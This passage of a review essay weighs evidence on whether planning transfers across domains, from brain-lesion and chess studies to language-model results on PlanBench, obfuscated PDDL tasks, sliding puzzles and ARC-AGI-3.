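| Healthy people | 8.67 |
| Damage outside the frontal lobes | 8.07 |
| Left frontal damage | 7.71 |
| Right frontal damage | 6.49 |

Only the frontal groups did significantly worse than healthy people. Among the 176 patients with brain scans, neither the presence of damage to the multiple-demand network nor the extent of that damage made a significant difference. The study is much larger than any by Duncan's group, but it measured extent as the percentage of each injury that fell inside the network. A small injury entirely inside the network scores 100%, while one four times as large and half inside scores 50%, even though it destroys twice as much of the network. Only 23 of the scanned patients had no damage to the network, which also made a difference harder to detect.

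Both groups of researchers agree that frontal damage can impair performance on unfamiliar problems. This is moderate support for a separate part, in that some of the brain's machinery serves many domains and is distinct from the machinery for language. It is less certain that this machinery plans. Completing a pattern does not require putting actions in order, and the multiple-demand network is also active during difficult perception. The network may do something that all hard thinking needs, such as holding the relevant facts in mind. If so, damage to it would impair performance in many domains even though it did not supply the skill for any of them, and skill in one domain would still not provide skill in another.

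Shallice and Cipolotti think the prefrontal cortex contains many subsystems rather than one all-purpose system. Some of their evidence comes from patients who can no longer work out what to say. One patient, ANG, described a simple scene correctly 34 times out of 34, but when she had to think of something to say about a picture of a single object, such as a telephone, she could not produce a sentence in any of six attempts. CH, a patient with a similar but milder impairment, scored in the high average range on the Progressive Matrices. If deciding what to say is a small act of planning, people can lose planning in one domain and still solve problems in others. That fits the view that planning develops separately in each domain, although a general planner that had lost its connection to speech would produce the same symptoms.

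### What chess players remember

Herbert Simon, one of the makers of GPS, also helped produce the best-known evidence of how much experts depend on knowledge. In 1973, he and William Chase showed chess players a position for a few seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. Masters did far better than beginners when the position came from a real game, but lost most of their advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Chase and Simon concluded that masters do better because they recognise familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, and remember each group as a unit, not because they have unusually good memories in general.

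Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, later modified this result. They combined studies from several fields and found that experts keep a moderate advantage even on random material. They attribute this to the few small, familiar groups of pieces that a shuffled chessboard still contains by chance. This advantage supports the theory of chunks, because an expert who relied only on the overall structure of a position would have nothing to recognise on a shuffled board.

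*Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* (2015) counted the chunks people recalled from chess positions. Rated players averaged 2.74 chunks from real positions and 1.30 from random ones, while people who did not play chess averaged 1.02 and 0.98. The difference between the groups on random positions was too small to be reliable in this experiment.

These experiments show that chess players have a large store of knowledge and that their memory skill transfers poorly, even to other arrangements of the same pieces. But the players only had to recall positions, not choose moves. A master might use the stored patterns to recognise a good move immediately, or to guide a search method that would also work in other games. Recall scores cannot distinguish these possibilities and provide no evidence about whether the brain has a separate part for planning.

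### Training in one skill to improve another

Chess masters are also more intelligent than average, which has led some researchers to hope that learning chess improves thinking in general. Psychologists distinguish near transfer, an improvement on tasks similar to the trained one, from far transfer, an improvement on very different tasks. If a child practises remembering strings of digits, getting better at remembering strings of letters would be near transfer, and getting better at reading would be far transfer.

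Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, analysed studies of training in chess, music and working memory. On average, the trained groups made small to moderate gains in other mental skills and schoolwork, but better-designed studies found smaller gains. Good designs give the comparison group another activity so that both groups expect to improve. The higher intelligence of chess masters may therefore mean only that intelligent people are more likely to take up chess or succeed at it.

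*Cognitive Training* (2022) pools 14 such analyses, covering 21,968 participants, and adds video games and exercise games to the list. Training produced near transfer, but far transfer was negligible and disappeared after corrections for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results. The true far-transfer effect varied little or not at all between studies, so the average is unlikely to hide a kind of training that works well.

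Other reviews are less uniformly negative. Of the 16 meta-analyses covered in *Training Willpower*, ten found near transfer and four found far transfer. But the review counts improvement in any untrained form of mental control as far transfer, and those skills are closer to the trained ones than schoolwork is to chess. A 2026 review of nine studies, *The effectiveness of serious games for training of attention and executive functions*, also reports consistent near transfer and mixed results for far transfer. Some of those studies found gains in mathematics or classroom behaviour.

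Far transfer is different from transfer across domains. The training studies test for far transfer, which means that an *improvement* in one domain carries over to another. Transfer across domains requires only that a person can plan in an unfamiliar domain, however good or bad their planning was to begin with. A PDDL planner that had solved a thousand blocks-world problems would be no better at planning deliveries afterwards, but it could still plan them. If people have a general planner that practice doesn't strengthen, chess lessons would teach them about chess without improving their schoolwork, which is what the best studies find.

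The training results are stronger evidence against another idea, that any demanding mental exercise improves planning. This evidence is still incomplete, because most of the programmes trained memory, attention or music, and few participants practised making plans.

A more direct test of transfer is to give people a complete but unfamiliar task and see whether they can plan at all. Healthy adults can solve tower puzzles they have never seen, and people can win the games in ARC-AGI-3 without instructions. These successes are evidence that planning transfers across domains, but only to domains that resemble ordinary life in some respects. Adults bring decades of experience with objects, obstacles and rules to any puzzle, and experimenters cannot remove that experience.

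## Whether language models can plan when familiar names are removed

With a language model, an experimenter can remove much of a planning task's familiarity by replacing every meaningful name in it with a random string. The result is an obfuscated task, which has the same logic as the original. In PDDL, the action of putting a block on the table looks like this:

```
(:action put-down
  :parameters (?x)
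  :precondition (holding ?x)
  :effect (and (ontable ?x) (handempty) (clear ?x)
               (not (holding ?x))))
```

After obfuscation, it might look like this:

```
(:action k3vz
  :parameters (?p1)
  :precondition (w8qd ?p1)
  :effect (and (b7nc ?p1) (m2jx) (r5ty ?p1)
               (not (w8qd ?p1))))
```

Removing the familiar names from a planning problem leaves every condition and effect in place, so a classical planner does equally well on both versions. A language model that relies on what it has read about blocks and tables should do worse on the version without those names.

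### The failures of early models

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a standard test for language models. It includes 600 blocks-world problems, and each prompt states all the rules. Two disguised versions replace the familiar names, one with random strings and the other, known as Mystery Blocksworld, with misleading words, so that picking up a block becomes "attack" and putting it down becomes "succumb".

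In a companion study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues gave the problems to GPT-4 with one worked example. It solved 206 of the 600 problems with ordinary names, 26 when the names were replaced with misleading words, and 12 when they were replaced with random strings. The researchers explained this by distinguishing between knowing which actions exist and what they do, and arranging those actions so that no step interferes with another. They thought that language models were good at the first and very bad at the second. A model could therefore write a convincing wedding plan, because nobody checks whether each step can be carried out.

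Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues concluded in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that language models cannot plan by themselves. In their view, a model retrieves something close to a plan it has seen, and obfuscating the names makes the right plan harder to retrieve. They recommended using models to suggest plans and separate programs to check them.

A drop in performance without familiar names is weak evidence that a model relies on them instead of searching for plans, because a system that searches but uses the names as hints would also get worse. A drop almost to zero is stronger evidence, since the prompt contained everything a planner needs. Researchers also told GPT-4 how to translate the misleading words back into the original terms about blocks. A model that could translate and then solve the ordinary problem should have scored about 34%,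 but GPT-4 scored only 10%.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) repeated the test on early versions of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The table also includes a result for o1-mini from *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024).

| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with one example | 34.3% | 4.3% | 2% |
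| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% | 3.5% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

o1-preview was a large advance, since no ordinary language model had reached 5% on the misleading version with the standard prompts, which contained at most one example and no other help. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati accepted that it seemed to do some approximate reasoning instead of only retrieving plans. But it still solved fewer than half as many problems when the familiar names were removed. Even with ordinary names, it solved only 24% of a set of larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps.

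### Newer models against specialist planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in total. The new tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, and can require more than 1,000 steps. The 2026 version of the paper includes Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

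Each model received the domain file, the problem file, two solved examples from other domains and a short checklist of mistakes to avoid. It had one attempt at each task and no tools, so it could not write and run a search program. A separate program checked every plan. For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues gave three leading classical planners 30 minutes per task. The best of them, Scorpion Maidu, had won one of the competition's tracks.

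| System | Solved with names | Solved without names | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |

GPT-3.5 solved no tasks, with or without familiar names. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the best classical planner when the names were present, and almost as many as the planner when they were removed. The best language models can therefore plan by themselves, at least on tasks of this kind.

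How much a model relies on familiar names also varies separately from its overall skill. GPT-5 solved 44 more tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro with familiar names, but only 10 more without them. A test that used only familiar names would have exaggerated how much better GPT-5 is at planning from the rules alone.

### Recognising a domain in disguise

A model might still recognise a familiar domain after its names are removed. Corrêa and colleagues inspected Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning and found that the model often identified a domain from its structure. For example, it recognised Sokoban from a grid of squares with things to push, although every name was a random string. It consistently recognised four of the eight domains and never the other four.

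| Domain | Recognised? | Gemini 3.1 Pro with names | Gemini 3.1 Pro without names | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Yes | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | Yes | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | Yes | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | Yes | 30 | 34 | 33 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | No | 44 | 40 | 23 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | No | 36 | 35 | 45 |
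| Rovers (exploring a planet) | No | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | No | 45 | 44 | 30 |

Gemini lost 7 tasks in the domains it did not recognise (4, 1, 1 and 1) and 7 in the domains it did. If recognition explained its success, its score should have fallen most in the unrecognised domains. In those domains it solved 134 tasks without names, compared with 129 for Scorpion Maidu and 142 for another planner, DecStar. These figures are the best evidence in the study that a model can plan without familiar cues. They are not conclusive, because a model may benefit from a resemblance that it never writes down. Small differences also mean little when each model has one attempt, as the gain of four tasks in Transport shows.

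Blocksworld is the clearest case of models using stored knowledge. Gemini's reasoning often followed the standard method of putting every block on the table first. This method requires hardly any search, so a plan of several hundred steps can be less impressive than its length suggests. Gemini also recognised the disguised version of Blocksworld, so it could use the same method there. A model that had learned the method but did not recognise the domain would be unable to use it, which may be why DeepSeek-R1 solved 19 Blocksworld tasks but only 3 in the disguised version.

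Rovers is Gemini's weakest domain relative to the planners. A task can involve up to 29 vehicles that have to collect samples, take pictures and send back data. Gemini solved 16 of the 45 tasks with familiar names, about half as many as Scorpion Maidu, and 15 without them, so unfamiliar names were not the main difficulty. Plan length doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either. The longest plan from LAMA, one of the classical planners, had 1,194 steps in both Rovers and Blocksworld, yet Gemini did well in Blocksworld. Corrêa and colleagues observe that language models do best where the same pattern of actions repeats, as when making sandwiches for one child after another.

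Uneven results like these don't necessarily show that a model learns to plan separately in each domain, because a general method can suit the structure of some domains better than others. With names removed, Gemini solved 15 Rovers tasks and 44 Spanner tasks. LAMA, which has no knowledge of any domain, also had uneven results, solving 34 Rovers tasks and only 15 Spanner tasks.

Gemini also wrote much longer reasoning for obfuscated tasks, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Some of its failures may therefore have happened because it was cut off, like a Soar run stopped too early, and a higher limit might have narrowed the gap.

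### Legal moves that lead nowhere

Two other studies found far less ability to plan. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters on 40,000 solved tasks from ten domains. On new tasks from the same domains, 82.9% of its plans were valid. It solved none of the 500 tasks from Rover and Briefcase, two domains that were not in its training.

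Some of what the model had learned carried over to the new domains, where it wrote actions in the correct form and seldom broke their preconditions. But its plans looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. It could do much of the first job described in the earlier PlanBench work, using actions correctly, but none of the second.

Belcamino and colleagues tried three changes to the training, and none led to any success in the new domains. In one, they gave every training task its own set of meaningless names, which lowered the score in the familiar domains to 71.4%. In another, they removed only step numbers and punctuation from the plans, and success in Blocksworld fell from 90% to 4%, although the actions were the same. In the third, they used reinforcement learning to reward plans that a checking program accepted, instead of plans that matched an example. The model then reached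 about 80% in the familiar domains with less training.

Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, tested larger models on a domain the models certainly knew: the eight puzzle, the sliding-tile puzzle that Soar solved. The models had to solve 50 random positions without running code. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% when the prompt included examples of a simple search. It solved 68% after up to three further attempts, in which it continued from where it had failed and was told how many moves the shortest solution needed.

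Schepanowski and Ling then tried to separate planning from keeping track of the board. They gave each model the current position and a list of legal moves, asked for one move, updated the board and asked again. No model solved any puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run.

This is weaker evidence that the models could not plan than it looks, because the test was harsh. The model saw only its previous move, not the earlier positions or any plan it had made, so it had to start planning again on every turn. Returning to an earlier position also ended the run, so a player who slid the wrong tile would fail by sliding it back, which is often the sensible way to correct a mistake. If a model chose well 90% of the time and any mistake ended the run, it would complete a 20-move solution only about 12% of the time.

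By October 2026, the best models no longer failed at this kind of puzzle. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, used a larger, four-by-four board, and many of the puzzles had blocked squares. The models had to write the whole solution in one response without tools. In the main test, each puzzle's shortest solution took 10 to 40 moves. Cheng and Ling measured separately how often every move in a plan was legal and how often a legal plan reached the goal.

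| Model | Plans that were legal | Legal plans that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.2% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.6% | 58.0% |

All the models followed the rules almost perfectly and differed mainly in whether they reached the goal. The strongest three also completed every puzzle in a second set, where each puzzle needed 50 or 60 moves. But their plans became wasteful. Although the prompt asked for a shortest solution, Astra used an average of 71 unnecessary moves on these puzzles.

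This success is somewhat less impressive because Cheng and Ling chose positions with a shortest solution in which every move brings a tile closer to its place. Random positions of the eight puzzle often require a player to first move a tile away from its place. Patients with left frontal damage found this kind of move difficult in the Tower of Hanoi. The results show that the best models can now organise long plans without tools, but not whether they can plan in an unfamiliar domain.

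### Size, reasoning training or the choice of tasks

Belcamino and colleagues trained a model that was tiny by current standards, and its training data contained only finished plans, without reasoning, from just ten domains. Any of these limitations could explain why it failed in new domains while Gemini succeeded. Belcamino and colleagues mention the model's size and the small number of domains as possible causes.

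Size alone does not enable a language model to plan without familiar names. Llama 3.1, an ordinary language model with 405 billion parameters, solved 62.6% of PlanBench's blocks problems with ordinary names but only 0.8% with misleading words. More recently, *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) reported a smaller decline after gradually replacing the names of facts and actions in 40 blocks problems. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model with 72 billion parameters, solved 27 of the problems with all the names intact, 19 with half of them replaced and 16 with all of them replaced. However, these problems were short, with solutions of at most ten steps.

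There is better evidence that reasoning training helps. When Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested models on the 600 problems with misleading words, without a worked example, GPT-4o solved none and o1-preview solved 317. They guessed that OpenAI had built o1 from a version of GPT-4o. If they are right, a difference in size is unlikely to explain the improvement. Corrêa and colleagues likewise think reasoning training is the likely reason GPT-5 solved 152 obfuscated tasks and GPT-4.1 solved none. Asking a model to write out its steps helps much less. When Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues did this with GPT-4, it solved 9% of the problems with misleading words.

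Reasoning may not help small models with every part of planning. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven open models of up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about planning tasks. Accuracy rose with model size and longer reasoning on questions about whether an action is possible and what it changes. It rose little on questions about which facts can ever become true, or which facts must hold at some point in every successful plan. In the three-block problem, for example, A must at some point have nothing on top of it.

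Huang and colleagues conclude that planning in language models depends on two abilities, and that strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. But a statistical model with two abilities predicted answers only slightly better than a model with one (86.1% compared with 84.7%). The second ability may also matter less for making plans than for answering questions about them, just as a person can find a way out of a building without being able to list the doors that every route passes through.

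The choice of tasks also has a large effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161 of the 360 competition tasks with familiar names, but only one of 50 eight-puzzle problems on its first attempt, even with the best of three prompts. Both studies used the same model, so its size and training can't explain the difference, although the prompts differed. A more likely reason is that steps interfere with each other more in the eight puzzle. A lift can deliver one passenger and then the next without undoing its earlier work, whereas putting one tile in place usually disturbs others. Kambhampati and colleagues similarly reported that language models wrote more workable plans when experimenters removed such interactions from the tasks.

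The eight-puzzle failures are also evidence that familiarity alone doesn't explain success. The puzzle is a standard example in AI textbooks, and the models were given its rules in plain English. Even so, in late 2025 they planned badly in it, while some of them handled obfuscated tasks that required far longer plans.

### What hidden names leave in place

Obfuscation hides the names in a domain but not its structure. The eight competition domains were public before the companies trained these models, so the models may have learned from similar tasks even if they did not recognise the obfuscated domains. A stronger test would use unpublished domains.

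*LeanPlan* (2026) reports such an experiment with three new domains. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a heuristic for each domain and a machine-checked proof that the heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost. A search program, not the model, then used the heuristic to find the best possible plans. Together they solved 67 of 270 tasks, while Scorpion, a leading planner for finding such plans, solved 51.

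The experiment resembles one that Nathan Helm-Burger proposed in reply to johnswentworth to test whether an agent can generate new heuristics or only reuse old ones. GPT-5.6 Sol generated useful heuristics for domains it could not have read about. Those domains may still resemble published ones, and the search took place outside the model. But part of what makes a planner efficient can evidently come from applying general skill to the description of a new domain.

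The models had also seen the format before, both in training data that includes PDDL files from many domains and in the two solved examples in Corrêa and colleagues' prompts. The results are therefore evidence of transfer from some formally described tasks to others, but much weaker evidence that a model could plan a banquet in a culture it had never read about, where nobody has listed the possible actions.

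A model can also do worse under obfuscation without planning any worse. Random strings are easy to confuse, and a long plan gives a model many chances to copy one wrongly. If unfamiliar names reduced a model's accuracy on each step from 99.9% to 99.8%, its chance of completing 200 steps without an error would fall from 82% to 67%, even if it chose the same plan. Such errors could account for Gemini 3.1 Pro's entire loss of 14 tasks.

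Finally, every obfuscated task comes with a complete and correct set of rules. A model that solves the task can plan when given such rules, but it has not had to work them out for itself.

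## Whether models can plan in worlds they have never met

A tester can hide the rules of a planning task as well as its names. The player then has to try actions, work out what they do and guess the goal before planning is useful. ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games, is the best-known test of this kind. The best language models scored below 1% on it in March 2026, but by November models from three companies scored close to 100%.

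### Games without instructions

The benchmark has 135 games. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and chooses an action, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a square. Nothing moves until the player acts. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial.

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LS20, a game whose rules the player is not told. The player must carry a symbol to a goal, and the symbol must match the goal in shape and colour. Touching certain markers changes the symbol. The player also has limited energy and can refuel at stations that each work only once.

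*ARC-AGI-3* explains how the designers tried to make the games new to everyone. They used no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". The games assume only basic ideas that all people share, for example that objects persist and collide. The designers considered two games probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. They published 25 games and kept 110 private, making the private ones harder and deliberately different. These steps limit the overlap between the games, but they cannot detect a resemblance to games that an AI company has generated for its own training.

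Ten members of the public tried each candidate game. The designers kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level on the first attempt.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If *h* is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished a level, and a model finishes it in *a* actions, the model's score for that level is

(*h* / *a*)²,

with a cap slightly above 1. A model that takes ten times as many actions as a person therefore gets 1%. Later levels also count for more, so that level 6 is worth six times as much as level 1. A model that completes only the first three of six levels at the human pace scores 29%, while one that completes all six with twice as many actions scores 25%. A low score can therefore mean that a model got stuck or that it was merely wasteful.

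### From below 1% to 100%

At the launch in March, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%. The table gives later scores from ARC Prize's *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It also includes scores on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

| Month in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Harness for ARC-AGI-3 |
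|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 99.9% | Provider adapter |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% | Not stated |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.1% | Not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% | Not stated |

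A harness is the software that gives a model memory, tools and a way to act. The standard harness has no tools and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. *Results* reports a score of 99.95% for GPT-6, which reached that level only with the adapter. The November scores may therefore come from similar set-ups and should not be compared with the 62.7% that Astra scored in the standard harness.

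### What the early models misunderstood

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. AI tools compared each model's reasoning with a written strategy for the game, and staff then checked the findings by hand.

The most common failure was to identify what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 found within six moves that one key turned a container and another poured paint from it. It never combined these facts into the required plan of pointing the container at the right place and then pouring. ARC Prize treats this as a faulty world model. It could also be a failure to find the goal, since a player that hasn't worked out that the paint should form a pattern can't plan how to make one.

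The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated LS20 as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks, and the two models interpreted other games as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban. They then wasted actions testing rules from the familiar game. These analogies hurt the models, whereas Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected analogies with distant fields to help a system cope with unexpected situations.

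Models sometimes won a level despite misunderstanding how the game worked. In a game called KA59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions on the false assumption that clicking teleported its character. The mistake happened not to matter there, but the second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus kept clicking on the targets.

### How much of the score is memory

Some of these failures may have come from the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had access to its past moves and brief notes but not to the ideas and plans behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

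OpenAI changed both settings, letting Sol keep its reasoning and giving it a summary of older material. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. ARC Prize had criticised GPT-5.5 for identifying the right objects in KA59 but never committing to a plan, but a model that lost its plan after each move would look much the same.

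François Chollet, who designed the benchmark and co-founded the foundation, accepted part of this complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general settings fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the benchmark. He rejects harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark. The article's headline comparison is misleading, however, because Sol's 38.3% comes from the easier public games, while Opus 5's 30.2% comes from private ones.

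The same dispute affects what the July scores can show about planning. Sol and Opus 5 scored nearly the same on ARC-AGI-2, but Opus scored almost four times as high on ARC-AGI-3. The gap could mean that two models equally good at finding rules can differ greatly in acting on them, or it could come from the test settings. The forum commenter intenex quotes a scorecard estimate that Sol would have scored about 30% with OpenAI's settings, which would remove the gap. The effort settings also differed. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus scored 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2 at the effort level used for ARC-AGI-3 and 90.4% at maximum effort.

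*Results* reports an even larger contrast from the autumn. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small scored similarly on ARC-AGI-2, at 83.9% and 81.7%, but on ARC-AGI-3 they scored 72.4% and 2.6%. It is hard to say how much of the ARC-AGI-3 gap reflects the models without knowing which harnesses were used, because a harness alone can produce a bigger difference. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% in the standard harness and 98.0% with the adapter.

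Astra had the same underlying ability to plan in both harnesses because its weights were the same, but the standard harness made it reconstruct the game and its own unfinished plans from notes before every move. Schepanowski and Ling's sliding-puzzle test had a similar flaw because it required one move at a time. Extra reasoning partly made up for the lost memory, raising Astra's score in the standard harness from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting.

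A harness can supply more than memory. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness built at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tested a much smaller change, instructing an agent to stop and report whenever it was unsure and using a script to tell it to continue without giving advice. Average scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points. Rodionov concludes that having information and tools is different from using them well, though the agent also used more computation, which may explain some of the gain.

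### Astra's notes

Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when its reasoning was preserved. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected that models might need much more exploration than people to solve these games.

Astra invented a shorthand for its notes. One entry, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists changes to two coloured mechanisms in the order Astra meant to make them. Other entries record where objects are, what each control does, and which way the player is facing. Together, the notes contain a state, actions and a plan, which are the parts of a formal planning task. They are good evidence that Astra worked out a description of the game, but only suggestive about how it chose its moves, because nobody altered the notes to see whether its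 play changed.

When ARC Prize let Astra run code, it wrote its own planning software. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program that found routes, then added rules for combat, a model of the guards' patrols, and a script that compared its predictions with what happened. GPS and Strips needed a person to describe each new domain, whereas Astra wrote both the description and the planner itself.

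### Giving a model the rules

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of the difficulty lies in discovering the rules. It contains 70 text games, each with its own hidden rules and goals. The player sees the state of each game as a short string of characters. In one game, using the letter "n" builds a bridge, but the bridge is too short to cross a triple barrier. The player can discover, by experimenting in a practice mode, that standing on a "~" triples the bridge's length.

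Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games when it had to discover the rules. When Battleday and colleagues gave it the rules and the winning condition but no strategic advice, it won 69. In the remaining game, it completed seven of the eight levels, up from two. It also almost stopped using the practice mode.

Gemini could therefore plan in nearly all these unfamiliar worlds once it had an accurate description. This is direct evidence of transfer across domains, from a model that had scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 a few months earlier. But the games don't test planning very hard. Most offer fewer than ten actions, and Gemini needed an average of only 46 steps on the levels that both it and people completed. Gemini also didn't have to remember what it had discovered, because the rules were written down.

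Battleday and colleagues then converted five public ARC-AGI-3 games into text. Gemini cleared every level in about as many steps as people took, which suggests that much of its earlier difficulty came from reading the picture grids. The ARC Prize Foundation had argued that it did not, because Opus 4.6 succeeded with the original grids when it used the Duke harness. But that harness let the model use code to extract and transform information from earlier frames, which may have made the grids easier to read.

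### Knowing the rules without finding the route

DiG-bench improved a model's knowledge of the rules and left its planning alone. Zeng and colleagues did roughly the reverse in one of their experiments. Their harness, Schema, has a language model write its current understanding of a game as a program that predicts the result of each action. The work then proceeds in four steps:

1. The model writes or revises the program, including what counts as an object and how actions affect it.
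2. The harness replays every past move through the program and reports any wrong predictions.
3. The model chooses a target, and a search such as A* looks for a sequence of actions that reaches it inside the program.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails.

The search can target either the end of the level or a situation that would test an uncertain rule, so it can also plan experiments.

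On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored about 20% in the standard harness, 58.7% in an ordinary coding harness and 99.2% in Schema. Zeng and colleagues removed parts of Schema one at a time to find out which ones mattered. For these tests they used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten games that took people the most actions.

| Version of Schema | Score on the ten games |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
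| Rules written in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No replay of past moves | 62.3% |
| No search tools | 59.2% |
| No checking while a plan runs | 52.4% |

The complete agent finished the fifth level of LS20 in 65 actions, while a version without the search tools took 233. In this level, the player has to meet a moving marker at the right moment, so that the marker rotates the symbol, and still have enough energy to reach the goal. The version without search entered the level with a program that had correctly predicted all 252 of the past moves it was checked against, and it worked out its route by reasoning. The complete agent's final plan began by moving down and then up, which brought the player and the marker together, and reached the goal 11 actions later.

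The agent had an accurate program for predicting what each action would do, but it was much worse at finding a short sequence of actions that worked. A system can therefore model a world well and still plan badly in it, so planning ability does not come automatically with a good world model.

The evidence is less clear than it looks. The 252 checks covered earlier moves, so the program may still have been wrong about something new in level 5, and some of the 233 actions may have gone toward discovering the error. The language model could also still plan in its own reasoning without the search tools, so the experiment compares two ways of planning and does not measure play without planning.

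Some of the difference in scores may also be due to chance. In the main experiment, Opus 4.8 with the complete version of Schema averaged 84.8% on the same ten games, 12 points more than in the table. The later test limited each game to 2,000 actions, but no level cleared in the main experiment had needed that many. Removing the search lowered the score by 14 points, not much more than this unexplained gap.

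In a longer test, Schema combined learning a world's rules with planning routes through it. The test, MazeBench, is a three-dimensional world of 256 connected rooms in which players look for 100 gems. With GPT-6 Astra as its model, Schema discovered around its 2,629th action that a player on ice keeps sliding until something blocks the way or the ice ends. Nearly 25,000 actions later, it entered a new room with an ice maze. It added the room's layout to its program and left the existing functions unchanged. A* then found a 38-action route to a gem, and every step went as predicted.

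Here a general search method planned in an arrangement the system had never seen, using rules it had learned itself. As with GPS and Strips, though, people had deliberately separated the search from the rules, so this success does not show how language models plan internally.

### Practice on similar games

The main doubt about the 2026 scores is whether the models had practised on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could generate lookalikes of the new games for training, as with the foundation's older puzzles. In a post quoted in a thread started by intenex, Chollet predicted in February that models would master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, but it took them about six months. He added that scores would "go up fast" if the big companies targeted it directly, as he believed they had done with ARC-AGI-2.

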